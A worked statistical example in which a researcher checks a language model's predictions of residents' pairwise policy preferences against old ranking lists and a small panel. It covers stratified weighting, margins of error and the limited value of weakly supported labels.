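Suppose a city has old lists in which residents named their five favourite policies out of 20. Nobody recorded which policies each resident knew about, so each list implies preferences only among the five policies it contains.

The 20 policies form 190 pairs. The lists strongly support one order for 60 of these pairs, meaning that at least five lists contain both policies and at least 80% of those lists agree on the order. For another 50 pairs, most of the lists that contain both policies favour one of them, but the support does not meet that standard. For the remaining 80 pairs, no list contains both policies.

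The researcher asks a language model which policy in each pair most residents would choose, varying the order and wording, and saves one prediction per pair. She then draws 20 pairs at random from each group and asks 15 new residents to choose between the policies in all 60 pairs. This takes 900 answers, compared with 2,850 for all 190 pairs. Because the number of residents is odd and each must choose, every pair has a majority.

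| Support from the lists | Pairs in the group | Pairs checked | Weight of each checked pair | List label matches the majority | Model matches the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 60 | 20 | 3 | 19 (95%) | 18 (90%) |
| Weak | 50 | 20 | 2.5 | 12 (60%) | 13 (65%) |
| None | 80 | 20 | 4 | No label | 12 (60%) |

To estimate the model's agreement across all 190 pairs, she multiplies its matches in each group by the weight:

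(18 × 3 + 13 × 2.5 + 12 × 4) / 190 = 134.5/190 ≈ 71%.

She would have reported 79% (86.5/110) if she had tested only pairs that the lists cover, and 90% if she had tested only those with strong support. All three figures are correct for their pairs, but only the 71% describes the whole set.

The unweighted result is 72% (43 matches out of 60), so weighting makes little difference here. It would matter more if the groups differed more in size. If the strong group had 150 pairs and the others had 20 each, with the same rates of agreement, the weighted result would be 84% and the unweighted result would still be 72%.

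For the margin of error, she adds up the uncertainty from the three groups. Each group contributes the square of its share of all pairs, multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*)/20, where *p* is the model's rate of agreement in that group:

(60/190)² × 0.9 × 0.1/20 + (50/190)² × 0.65 × 0.35/20 + (80/190)² × 0.6 × 0.4/20 ≈ 0.0034.

The square root is 0.058, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of 11.4 percentage points. The 95% interval is therefore roughly 59% to 82%. This calculation treats the checked pairs as a tiny part of each group, but she checked between a quarter and two-fifths of every group. Allowing for that would narrow the interval to about 61% to 80%.

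Neither interval accounts for the choice of judges, and another 15 residents might produce different majorities in close pairs. The intervals also don't indicate how well the model would do with 20 other policies. Each policy appears in six of the checked pairs on average, so if the model misjudges one policy, it may get several pairs wrong. *STATe-of-Thoughts* deals with a similar problem in another experiment by repeatedly resampling the arguments instead of treating every comparison as independent. The researcher could do the same with policies and judges.

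The results support using the list labels for pairs with strong support, where 19 of 20 matched the direct majority. The sample is small, so the true rate could be as low as about 76%. Labels with weak support are much less useful, because they matched the majority in 12 of 20 pairs, and coin tosses would do at least that well 25% of the time.

The weak labels would also be a poor benchmark for the model. Given the numbers of correct answers in the table, the model could agree with the weak labels on as few as 5 of the 20 pairs or as many as 19, depending on how many errors they share. High agreement might just mean that both are wrong about the same pairs.

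On the 110 pairs that the lists cover, the model and the lists matched the majority about equally often, in an estimated 78.6% and 79.1% of pairs. The model also predicts the 80 pairs that the lists don't cover, but its 12 matches out of 20 there are no better evidence of skill than the weak labels' matches. The model's agreement with the majority appears to fall from 90% in the strong group to 60% in the group with no support, though a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

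Even if the fall is real, the model may not be the cause, because the agreement ceiling is lower when residents are divided. With a 60–40 split, even a perfect predictor of the city's majority would match a panel of 15 only 79% of the time. The researcher should check the votes in the eight uncovered pairs that the model got wrong. If most of them split 8–7, they are weak evidence against the model, but if most split 13–2, the model is getting clear preferences wrong.

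The model wouldn't save the city much work in a larger survey. If each of the two possible answers is correct about half the time, 71% agreement corresponds to an *R*² of about 0.17. By Kim's formula, the model's predictions could then reduce the number of pairs people need to judge by at most 17%. In the strong group, where agreement is 90%, the limit would be 64%, but the city already has good labels for those pairs.

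The researcher would gain more by asking the 15 residents about the 30 weak pairs and 60 uncovered pairs that they haven't judged. This would take another 1,350 answers and give the city a direct majority for every pair that lacks strong support from the lists.
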